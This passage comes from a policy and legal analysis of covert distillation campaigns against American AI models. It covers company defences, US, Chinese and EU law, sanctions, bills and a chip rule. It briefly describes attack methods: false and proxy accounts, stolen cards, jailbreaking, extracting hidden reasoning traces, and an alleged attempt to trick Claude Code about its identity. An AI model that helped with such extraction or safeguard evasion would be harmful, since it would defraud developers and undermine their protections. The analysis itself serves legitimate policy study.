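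### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had a similar problem that summer. On 30 September, it said in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had recently stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity it found dated from the first week of July. OpenAI said the operators had not broken its encryption or reached stored user conversations.

On 20 November OpenAI announced stronger defences, including classifiers, account enforcement and extra model training. In its internal tests, attempts to recover reasoning from earlier requests succeeded on average 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に*, 2026). If each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 500 tries for one success, up from about two.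 That gives OpenAI many more opportunities to notice and ban the account.

With OpenAI's defences, the success rate for extracting a model's reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to DoNews' machine-written summary, *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026). According to the same summary, OpenAI used six attacking models in the tests and bans between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation.

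The two companies' results complement each other. OpenAI ran a controlled test, so it knew about every attempt, but it chose the attackers itself. Anthropic measured what real distillers took, but could count only those it had found. Both reported very large improvements, and their headline figures cover only reasoning.

Less is public about Google's defences. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, says Google DeepMind is banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. The sources are two unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions, and AIAIAI.FYI labels the story a rumour.

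### What companies can do together

A company that bans an account can help its competitors by telling them which payment details or network addresses the account used. In February Anthropic said it was sharing such technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI also shares such indicators. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decided to work together against distillation attacks.

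Sharing information matters because the labs spread their requests over several companies' models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the labs do this deliberately, to avoid detection at any single point, and recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers. The agencies list both Claude and Gemini models for MiniMax, so Anthropic alone would see only part of that campaign.

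Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly identifies a start-up as a distiller and its competitors act on the warning, the start-up could lose access to all the best American models at once. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the leading labs' industry body, recognises part of this problem. It aims to raise awareness without discouraging legitimate uses, including distillation that the model's developer has authorised, and says this balance is hard to strike. Anthropic's June request for clearer antitrust rules suggests that legal uncertainty also limits how much competitors tell each other.

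### Where the distillers go next

David Sacks thinks companies' own defences reduce the need for state action. The results from Anthropic and OpenAI partly support him. Both companies made large improvements within months, without any new law, and they can change a classifier much faster than Congress can change a statute. Much of the extraction that alarmed Washington in July took place before these defences existed.

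But Sacks's argument works only if most companies with a model worth distilling defend it well. Anthropic doubts they will without encouragement. It said it had published its methods partly to persuade other developers, platforms and companies that host models to adopt defences, because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model.

Crackdowns may already have pushed distillers from one company to another. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Chinese developers began targeting Google's newest Gemini 4 models after Anthropic and OpenAI had cracked down, and Google is now their main target. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since distillers also target models because they are new, as MiniMax did with Claude.

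Even if Anthropic's defences worked perfectly, a rival could keep most of the benefit of distillation by switching to another company's model. Suppose Gemini's answers are 90 per cent as useful as Claude's for training a coding model. A lab that loses access to Claude and sends all its requests to Gemini gives up only a tenth of the benefit, while Anthropic records a 100 per cent fall in distillation of Claude. The loss would be larger for skills in which Claude is far ahead, and larger still if Google's defences became as strong as Anthropic's, because the lab would then have to use weaker models. No company can block access to some of those models. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to download.

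## Is unauthorised distillation already illegal?

Training a model on a competitor's outputs is probably legal in the United States, but several of the methods Chinese labs reportedly used to get those outputs are probably illegal. No court has yet decided either point in a distillation case.

In a covert distillation campaign, a lab gets answers from Claude and then trains a model on them. Official and press accounts of the law seem to contradict each other because they fit different parts of this process. In July Scott Bessent spoke of "IP theft", which fits the false accounts and stolen cards used to get the answers better than it fits the training, although the usual legal name for such conduct is fraud. Reuters wrote in November that distillation is not illegal, which fits the training.

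*License to Distill*, a legal analysis by the investment firm Variant, finds that Anthropic has strong claims over access and weak ones over training. Variant wants smaller companies to be able to distil frontier models, so this conclusion suits it. But Sokhansanj (2026), who supports government action against mass distillation, reaches much the same conclusion in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. Even the joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI calls distillation "a legitimate and useful technique", though it says the labs' methods of access violate the American companies' terms of use.

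As of early December 2026, no lawsuit or prosecution over distillation appears to have become public. AI companies do sue over trade secrets, but the suits described in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* are against competitors and former employees. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. Lawyers therefore have to reason from statutes and cases about other things, such as scraped websites and police databases.

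### Breach of contract

To win a claim for breach of contract, Anthropic would have to prove that the defendant agreed to its terms and broke them, and that the breach caused it a loss. Its access terms require accurate account information and forbid customers from sharing credentials, reselling access or bypassing protective measures. Its anti-training terms forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". An operator who opened accounts under false names clearly broke the access terms.

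The anti-training terms may be unenforceable because of preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Contract law is state law and copyright law is federal, so a court can dismiss a contract claim that is really an attempt to control copying, even when nobody owns a copyright in the material.

American courts disagree about when copyright law preempts a contract claim. Genius, a website that publishes lyrics it doesn't own, sued Google for copying them from its pages in breach of the site's terms. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law preempted the claim. Henderson and Lemley consider this almost exactly the same situation as distillation. The appeals court in Chicago took a different view in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) and enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database. A court could also refuse to enforce the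 anti-training terms as a restraint on competition, but the distiller would have to show that they harm competition, which is difficult when Anthropic is one lab among many.

Anthropic has itself argued for preemption. When Reddit sued it for scraping the site in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic replied that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026 a federal court rejected that argument when deciding which court should hear the case, and sent it back to state court. The ruling helps any company with terms to enforce, including Anthropic, but a distiller's lawyers could still quote Anthropic's arguments against the company.

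The access terms are less likely to be preempted, because lying about who you are has little to do with copying. Anthropic would still have to show that the lie itself cost it money. Variant explains that when the social media company X sued the data collector Bright Data, the court accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim because the only loss X described came from copying and selling data.

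If a lab uses false accounts and pays with stolen cards, Anthropic can claim the unpaid bills. If the lab pays in full, Anthropic has been paid for everything it supplied, and its real complaint is that it now faces a stronger competitor. That harm comes from training on the outputs, so a court that followed the Bright Data ruling could refuse to award compensation for it.

Proxy services create a further difficulty because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that layers of accounts and intermediaries make it hard to establish who the parties are. The proxy service accepted Anthropic's terms when it opened the accounts, but the lab behind it may never have agreed to them.

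### Copyright

To claim copyright infringement, Anthropic must own a work that the distiller copied. A distiller copies only Claude's answers, and American law doesn't recognise a machine as an author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner had named a machine as its sole author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026.

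If anyone owns a copyright in an answer, it is probably the user, but a prompt alone is rarely enough to establish one. In the Copyright Office's example, a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare hasn't written the poem, because the rhymes and words come from the technology. But a programmer who gives Claude original code to repair may own the parts of that code that appear in the answer.

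Anthropic also transfers any rights it might have in the outputs to its customers. Under its commercial terms, as quoted in Terms.Law's *How do other AI platforms compare?* (2023), the customer "owns its Outputs". The transfer depends on the customer obeying the terms, so a distiller might not receive those rights. But that hardly helps Anthropic, because it would keep only the rights it had to begin with, which are probably none.

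Anthropic could instead base a claim on Claude's weights or training data, but an automated process sets the weights, and the distiller never sees them. Copyright in a collection of data protects only its creative selection and arrangement, which Claude's answers don't reveal. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act's rule against getting around technical locks sounds closer to evading a ban, but it applies only to locks that protect a copyrighted work.

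Anthropic would also have to argue against the defence it has used in other cases. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for training on their books, and the court accepted that the training was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Anthropic later settled the part of the case about pirated copies for $1.5 billion. Against distillers, it could cite *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which a court rejected fair use for a start-up that had copied legal summaries to train a competing research tool. But winning with that argument would also help authors who sue Anthropic.

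### Trade secrets and economic espionage

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, Anthropic would have to prove that it took reasonable steps to keep information secret, that the information was valuable because it was secret, and that the defendant obtained it by "improper means" or used it knowing that someone else had obtained it that way. Improper means include misrepresentation, which fits the use of false accounts. They exclude reverse engineering, or working backwards from a product to learn how it works, although Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* notes that courts allow contracts to forbid it. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), a paper on using AI to take software apart, concludes that trade secret law restricts reverse engineering only when it involves some other legal violation. A lab that used an honest account would therefore have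 a much better defence than one that used thousands of false ones.

Identifying the secret the lab took is harder. Anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from Claude, so Anthropic would have to argue that millions of them together reveal something secret about the model. Its best precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, about a bot that collected life insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could look up one quote, but the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that collecting a huge number by bot could be improper. Sokhansanj thinks the case doesn't extend to distillation, because it concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Compulife's database was also already complete when the bot scraped it, while Claude generates most of its answers on request.

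The legal case against distillation is stronger when it uses hidden reasoning traces. Writing in July, Sokhansanj accepted that the analysis would change if distillers could get the full reasoning that companies keep private, but saw no evidence that they could. Anthropic's later disclosures suggest that distillers had been getting a lot of it.

A court could well find that Anthropic's encryption and classifiers are reasonable steps to keep the traces secret, and the company's experiment with student models is evidence that the secrecy is valuable. A defendant could reply that reasoning about how to repair a customer's software isn't Anthropic's secret, particularly if the terms give it to the customer as an output. One company has sued for trade secret theft over prompts that bypassed a model's restrictions, but Sokhansanj reports that the case settled before the court ruled on the merits.

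Lawyers disagree about the broader theory too. Sarah Tishler, a trade secret litigator, said it was "not clear" whether distillation is illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Some scholars think distillation violates the 2016 Act.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes trade secret theft a crime. Prosecutors would first have to identify a trade secret, as Anthropic would in a civil case. For the most serious offence, they would also have to prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. The American agencies' judgement that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns is of limited use, because the offence depends on what the labs knew and intended.

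### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed their authorisation, and obtain information. It regulates access and has no rule about training. According to Just Security, the CFAA may fit the campaigns more directly than the Economic Espionage Act.

Breaking a website's terms usually doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because he had permission to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, a customer with a genuine Claude account who secretly trains a rival model on Claude's outputs probably doesn't violate the CFAA either.

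The law is much clearer about stolen credentials. In *United States v. Cuomo*, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had extracted protected records from a public state website by entering other people's details. The ruling would be a useful precedent against proxy services that use access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Courts have also accepted that someone lacks authorisation if they return through false accounts after a company has revoked their access.

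The law is less clear on false accounts that Anthropic hasn't yet banned, because Anthropic did grant access, though to a fictitious customer. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether access is unauthorised only when someone bypasses a technical barrier, or also when they break limits set in contracts and policies. Prosecutors therefore can't be sure that evading Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies counts as unauthorised access.

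A lab that uses a proxy can also argue that Anthropic banned the proxy's accounts, not the lab. Anthropic could remove much of this doubt by writing to the lab and telling it to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that Power Ventures no longer had permission to enter Facebook's systems after Facebook sent it such a letter.

To sue under the CFAA, Anthropic would have to show at least $5,000 in losses, and courts differ on what counts. Some accept the cost of investigating an intrusion and strengthening defences, which Anthropic could probably show after months of tracing campaigns. Others require harm to the computer systems, and a paying distiller whose requests Claude answers normally may cause none. Prosecutors don't always have to prove that loss, which makes the CFAA more useful to the government than to Anthropic.

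### Wire fraud

Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property through a material lie, carried out using interstate or international communications. Prosecutors also have to prove intent to defraud. The statute fits operators who use stolen cards very well, since they lie about who is paying and get a valuable service for nothing. Anthropic can't sue under it, so the government would have to bring the case.

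An operator who uses a false name but pays the full price has a better defence, although *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) weakened it. In that case, a contractor had won painting work by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions without requiring proof that he meant to cause the customer a financial loss. A distiller therefore can't defeat a fraud charge merely by showing that it paid Anthropic in full.

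Prosecutors would still have to identify the property the distiller obtained. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that depriving someone of information they need to make an economic decision isn't property fraud, so it probably isn't enough on its own that Anthropic lost the chance to refuse a Chinese customer. Computing time is a better candidate because Anthropic sells it, but the defence could argue that the lab merely bought a service. Hidden reasoning traces might also qualify, since the Court treated a newspaper's confidential business information as property in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987).

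### A lab in Beijing buys transcripts

A reseller could open 1,000 Claude accounts with false identities, pay for some with stolen cards and replace accounts as Anthropic bans them. It could sell access to ordinary Chinese programmers, log every request and answer, and sell the logs to a lab in Beijing that trains a model on them. Uren describes sales of this kind, and Anthropic accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts this way.

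The lab's position would be very different if it had hired the reseller to ask Claude particular questions. The table compares the two arrangements.

| Claim | Against the reseller | Against a lab that buys existing logs | Against a lab that directs the reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Strong on access terms, if Anthropic can prove a loss | Weak, because the lab made no agreement | Better, if the reseller acted for the lab |
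| Copyright | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Trade secrets | Weak for answers, arguable for hidden traces | The same, if the lab had reason to know how the reseller got them | The same, with knowledge easier to prove |
| Economic espionage | Needs a trade secret and an intended or known benefit to a foreign government | The same, plus knowledge that the secret was stolen | The same, with knowledge easier to prove |
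| CFAA | Strong after a ban or with stolen keys | Weak, because the lab accessed nothing | Strong, if the lab joined in a plan for unauthorised access |
| Wire fraud | Strong for stolen cards | Weak, unless the lab joined the scheme | Strong, if the lab knew about the false accounts or cards |

The strongest claim against the buyer is under trade secret law, which covers people who knowingly acquire a secret from someone who stole it. The buyer would find it hard to plead ignorance, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and has publicly described the market for fake accounts. But a court would still want evidence that this particular buyer knowingly acquired a secret. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed xAI's suit because it hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used secrets from former xAI employees. And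 if the logs contain only ordinary answers, they may not include any trade secrets.

The ordinary law on receiving stolen goods doesn't solve this. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the federal appeals court in New York held that computer code a programmer had uploaded from his employer wasn't stolen "goods" because it was intangible. The same objection would probably apply to transcripts. The clearest copyright in them may belong to the reseller's customers, whose own code and writing appear in the prompts.

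MiniMax is much more legally exposed than SenseTime, which Anthropic has also accused. Anthropic says MiniMax secretly owned the proxy service that collected its transcripts, so MiniMax could hardly claim to be an innocent buyer.

### Chinese and EU law

China has a rule that may fit this conduct better than any American statute. Its revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses from obtaining or using another business's lawfully held data through fraud or by evading technical controls, if this harms that business's lawful interests and disrupts competition. Because the rule covers using data as well as obtaining it, it could apply to training. Anthropic would still have to persuade a Chinese court that it "holds" answers Claude writes on request, and that it was harmed in a market it refuses to serve. A copyright claim would be less promising. In a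 2023 case, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture but gave it to the user, who had chosen and adjusted the prompts.

In the European Union, contract and trade secret law are again the main possibilities. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) discusses Anthropic's accusations under both, among other subjects. The EU's trade secrets directive lets people study a product they lawfully possess unless a valid duty restricts them. Like American law, it also covers a buyer who should have known the seller was disclosing a secret unlawfully.

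Contract terms may be easier to enforce in Europe. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court held that the database directive didn't stop an airline from using contracts to restrict the use of flight data that had no copyright or database protection. The ruling removes one argument similar to American preemption, but the terms would still have to satisfy national contract and competition law. They also wouldn't bind a lab that bought transcripts from someone else.

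### The gap in American law

Using stolen cards or access keys is already illegal, so Congress doesn't need a new law for that. It could usefully clarify whether opening an account under a false identity is unauthorised access even if the user has never been banned. The larger gap is that American law may not apply to a lab that trains on answers somebody else obtained by fraud, unless the lab helped with the fraud or the transcripts contain a trade secret.

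This partly resolves the difference between Amodei and the signatories of the July industry letter, who wanted legal action only against "unlawful" extraction. Existing law already gives the signatories much of what they need against the operators of false accounts, but it gives Amodei much less against a lab that buys logs from those operators.

A general law against distillation would cover such a lab, but also much other conduct. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Congress in May 2025 that it should criminalise intentional distillation that violates terms of service, according to Just Security. Under that approach, AI companies could expand a criminal offence by changing their terms. An American start-up that trained a small model on answers it had paid for could face prosecution for the same offence as a lab that used stolen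 cards. Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislatures, rather than companies' terms, determine which uses of AI are harmful. Sokhansanj opposes new property rights in model outputs because they would let frontier labs learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from the labs.

A narrower law could penalise anyone who buys or trains on model outputs they know were obtained through fraud or stolen credentials. Ordinary distillation would remain legal, and courts wouldn't have to decide who owns Claude's answers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, considers existing American law insufficient against industrial-scale campaigns. It also stresses the difficulty of prosecuting people in China, which a better definition of the offence wouldn't remove.

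Congress would also have to decide how far liability extends. A lab that knowingly buys stolen transcripts is an easy case. A much harder one is an American company that trains on the outputs of that lab's model after reading in the news that the lab may have distilled Claude.

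## What have governments done or proposed?

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have penalised a company for distillation. The United States had publicly accused six Chinese companies and advised American companies on protecting themselves, and Congress was considering a bill to name and sanction distillers. The toughest new measure in force was a Commerce Department rule on chips, which restricts Chinese companies' access to computing power whether or not they distil anyone's models.

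Some of this work had started before Amodei asked for "policy interventions" in July. In April, the White House promised to act, a day after a House committee approved the sanctions bill.

### Guidance and intelligence sharing

The White House set out its position in a memorandum called NSTM-4, which Michael Kratsios sent to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it describes industrial-scale campaigns that use proxy accounts and jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get a model to break its own restrictions. The Associated Press reported the memo as a vow to crack down, in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Kratsios actually promised less than that. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes his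 commitments, under which the administration would:

- tell American AI companies who was trying to distil their models, and how
- help the companies coordinate their defences
- develop best practices with them
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

A memorandum like this instructs federal agencies. It creates no offence and places no duty on Chinese labs or American AI companies. Only the last commitment concerns punishment, and the administration could keep it without punishing anyone. IAPS wanted the White House to add specific ways of holding distillers accountable and a policy on the link between distillation and access to chips. Six months later, the executive branch still had no comprehensive policy on distillation, as Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

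GovExec (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum in June directed officials including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and NSA director Joshua Rudd to work with companies to keep advanced models from being stolen or copied. Distillation was one of several concerns. The memorandum also covered data centre security, which matters more for preventing the theft of a model's weights than for preventing distillation.

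The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed official accusation in their joint advisory of 8 September. The agencies listed which American models several of the six companies had allegedly distilled, and for which skills. For example, they accused StepFun of using nine Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic abilities of its Step 4 model. They also wrote that MiniMax had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software work and had tried to trick the assistant into believing it was a MiniMax product.

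The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, which went further than Anthropic had. They inferred this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which is weak evidence because a large campaign may still add little to a model. Just Security, which supports sanctions, wrote in the spring that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular lab.

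Some of the advisory's dates are also wrong or badly explained. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of the twelve is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until the end of September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, a month before the oldest Claude model on the list. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the mismatch. The errors don't make the accusation false, but they would be embarrassing in a case for sanctions.

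The advisory has no legal force either. The agencies recommend that companies watch for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. The agencies also want companies to compare findings with each other, but American competitors that exchange information risk an antitrust complaint.

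A narrow exchange of information about fraudulent accounts would probably survive an antitrust challenge in court, according to Just Security, but a company's lawyers would have to judge each case, and cautious lawyers will limit what they allow. The government addressed a similar problem in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress wrote that protection into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute, a think tank, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation. The information-sharing bill that Adam Schiff and three other members of Congress introduced in July would write the protection into law, as Anthropic had asked in June.

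### Sanctions and the Entity List

The sanctions and Entity List designations that Scott Bessent threatened in July are different powers, and the administration can use both without a new law. Just Security compares four powers that could apply to the Chinese labs:

| Power | Effect on the lab | What the government must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to send it American goods and technology, which Commerce can refuse by default | Reasonable cause to believe that it is involved in activities against American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of this |
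| Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | At their strongest, they freeze its American property and stop Americans from doing business with it | A national emergency over a foreign threat, and conduct that the president's order covers |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Restricts its access to American capital markets | It works in China's defence or surveillance technology sector |
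| Section 1260H list of the Defense Department | Restricts government procurement, with the rules taking effect in 2026 and 2027 | It qualifies as a Chinese military company |

The first two could be used to punish distillation directly, while the last two depend on a lab's connections to the Chinese military and would apply equally to a lab that had never distilled anything.

An Entity List designation requires the least evidence, only "specific and articulable facts", and Just Security thinks the campaigns in Anthropic's February post already met that standard. But a listing restricts what suppliers can send to a lab, and doesn't stop Americans from downloading the lab's open-weight models. It may not stop the lab from using Claude either, since Kevin Wolf, the former export official, says querying a model through an API isn't exporting it. Commerce put Zhipu on the list in January 2025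 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic still counted millions of exchanges from the company in 2026.

IEEPA sanctions can reach more people. An existing order on cyberattacks covers theft by computer for commercial advantage and might already apply. Just Security recommends a new order written for distillation instead, because it could include penalties short of a complete freeze. For example, the government could forbid American cloud companies from supplying a lab with computing power for training, or sanction the proxy services and individual researchers involved. A 2022 law on intellectual property also allows sanctions, but the government would have to show that model outputs are trade secrets, which is as uncertain as in a civil case.

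Just Security suggests starting with Entity List designations and moving to full sanctions only if the labs continue, with clear conditions for lifting each penalty. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, which is one reason for caution. The United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics.

Shortly before Bessent's threat, the administration had postponed the same kind of action. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, so the remaining obstacle to listing DeepSeek was political.

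According to Zhou, the government had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October. A month later, Hansen (2026) was still urging such listings in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

Commerce added seven companies to the Entity List in late November, including a subsidiary of Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of distillation. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies the subsidiary as Apex Enterprise Solutions, based in Singapore. The other six are affiliates of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of routing restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the government's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Commerce didn't claim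 that any diversion had occurred.

The reason for the listings had nothing to do with distillation, but Alibaba may still lose computing power. One of the listed companies, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Commerce filed the listings four days after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, so fear of friction with Beijing evidently doesn't rule out every listing. However, seven companies in South-East Asia are a much less provocative target than DeepSeek or Moonshot.

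### Bills against distillation

The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. Its stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed American models.

The bill targets "model extraction attacks". LegisLetter's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* summarises the definition as evading the owner's access controls to query a closed model, with the aim of replicating it or training a competitor. The bill does not cover ordinary distillation of an open-weight model or a company's distillation of its own model.

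According to Just Security, the executive branch would have 180 days after the bill became law to determine which foreign entities had carried out such attacks and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. It would also have to report what help foreign governments had given. A report to Congress would follow 30 days later, with annual updates for three years, and the government would publish the names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".

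Commerce and the committee that runs the Entity List would then vote on whether to list the attackers and some of their majority-owned affiliates. Including affiliates would make it harder for a lab to avoid restrictions by using another company in the same group. Separately, the president could freeze the attackers' American property under IEEPA. The bill requires officials to investigate and to consider a listing, but leaves the penalties to their discretion. Just Security describes this discretion as a strength because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a lab stopped its attacks. The discretion would also let an administration that wanted to avoid friction with Beijing publish a list of attackers and do nothing more.

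The process would be slow compared with the development of AI models. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first assessment would be due on 30 June and the report to Congress on 30 July. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, according to The Business Times, so it could release another before the government had named anyone.

The bill would sanction foreign attackers, but it wouldn't make distillation a crime or give Anthropic a new right to sue, so it falls short of the clear prohibition the company requested in May. It also may not cover a lab that only buys transcripts, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, because the bill's definition depends on querying the model. The government could name the reseller as a supplier of fraudulent accounts, but the reseller's customer in Beijing might avoid sanctions.

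The Center for Data Innovation objects that the definition is too broad and relies heavily on violations of terms of service, which AI companies write themselves. The sanctions apply to foreign entities, so they pose less risk to American start-ups than a general criminal ban would. But American cloud providers would have to check whether their customers were on the list or belonged to a listed company. Full IEEPA sanctions would also raise difficult questions for American companies that have built products on a sanctioned lab's open-weight models.

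The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously for the bill on 22 April. In June, Huizenga tried to attach it to a larger bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It still wasn't law in mid-November, when Hansen called on the government to pass it. The committee's vote suggests that few members object to the idea, but seven months without a law suggests that Congress did not treat it as urgent.

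A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would help companies defend themselves. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, announced it in October. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from legitimate sharing between developers of open models. That definition could be useful beyond this bill, since neither Amodei nor Anthropic has offered a precise one.

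The restriction to four countries makes little practical difference to technical standards. A classifier that detects attempts to extract reasoning traces works the same way regardless of who makes the attempt, and an AI company often can't tell which country a proxy service's customer is in.

Unlike Amodei, Harrigan thinks distillation could help China overtake the United States. He fears that Chinese labs will stay six to twelve months behind for "5 to 10%" of the cost, wait for American companies to run short of money, then use their savings to "leapfrog" them. His percentage looks too low if he means the full cost of a frontier model, because a lab that distils still has to pretrain its own model. His broader worry is more plausible, since a lab can put the money and computing power it saves by distilling into its own research.

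Support for penalties has continued in the House. In a joint committee report of 20 November on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended sharing threat information and penalizing "illicit extraction". The report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models, a stronger conclusion than the public evidence supports. Its classified annex may contain better evidence, but outsiders can't check. The report also accuses American firms of helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, a problem that sanctions on Chinese labs alone would not address.

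### Measures against using Chinese models

Other proposals would discourage Americans from using Chinese models, regardless of how the developers trained them. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped embarrassment would reduce the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. In November it wasn't clear whether the plan had much support within the administration or would become a formal rule.

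In September Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported. The House committees' November report explains why lawmakers might prefer this to a ban. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier. The committees found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

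Two other proposals in Congress, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) and section 1651 of the Senate's defence authorisation bill, concern Chinese models themselves. Section 1651 includes a clause on derivative models, which developers make by modifying or building on an existing model. How broadly Congress defines that term could greatly affect American companies that have adapted Qwen or Kimi for their own products.

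None of these measures requires evidence of distillation. A Chinese lab that trained its model entirely on its own data would lose American customers along with the labs Anthropic accuses, while a lab that distilled Claude for use only in China would lose nothing. Amodei gave a similar reason in July for not supporting a ban.

### The November rule on computing power

On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule against Chinese companies' remote use of restricted American chips, which export rules had not covered. This kind of rule takes effect before the department has finished considering public comments.

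The rule came into force on 19 November and uses licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that it increases scrutiny of chip sales to data centres run by third parties and extends licence requirements to five more countries. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to close loopholes that China had been exploiting "for years".

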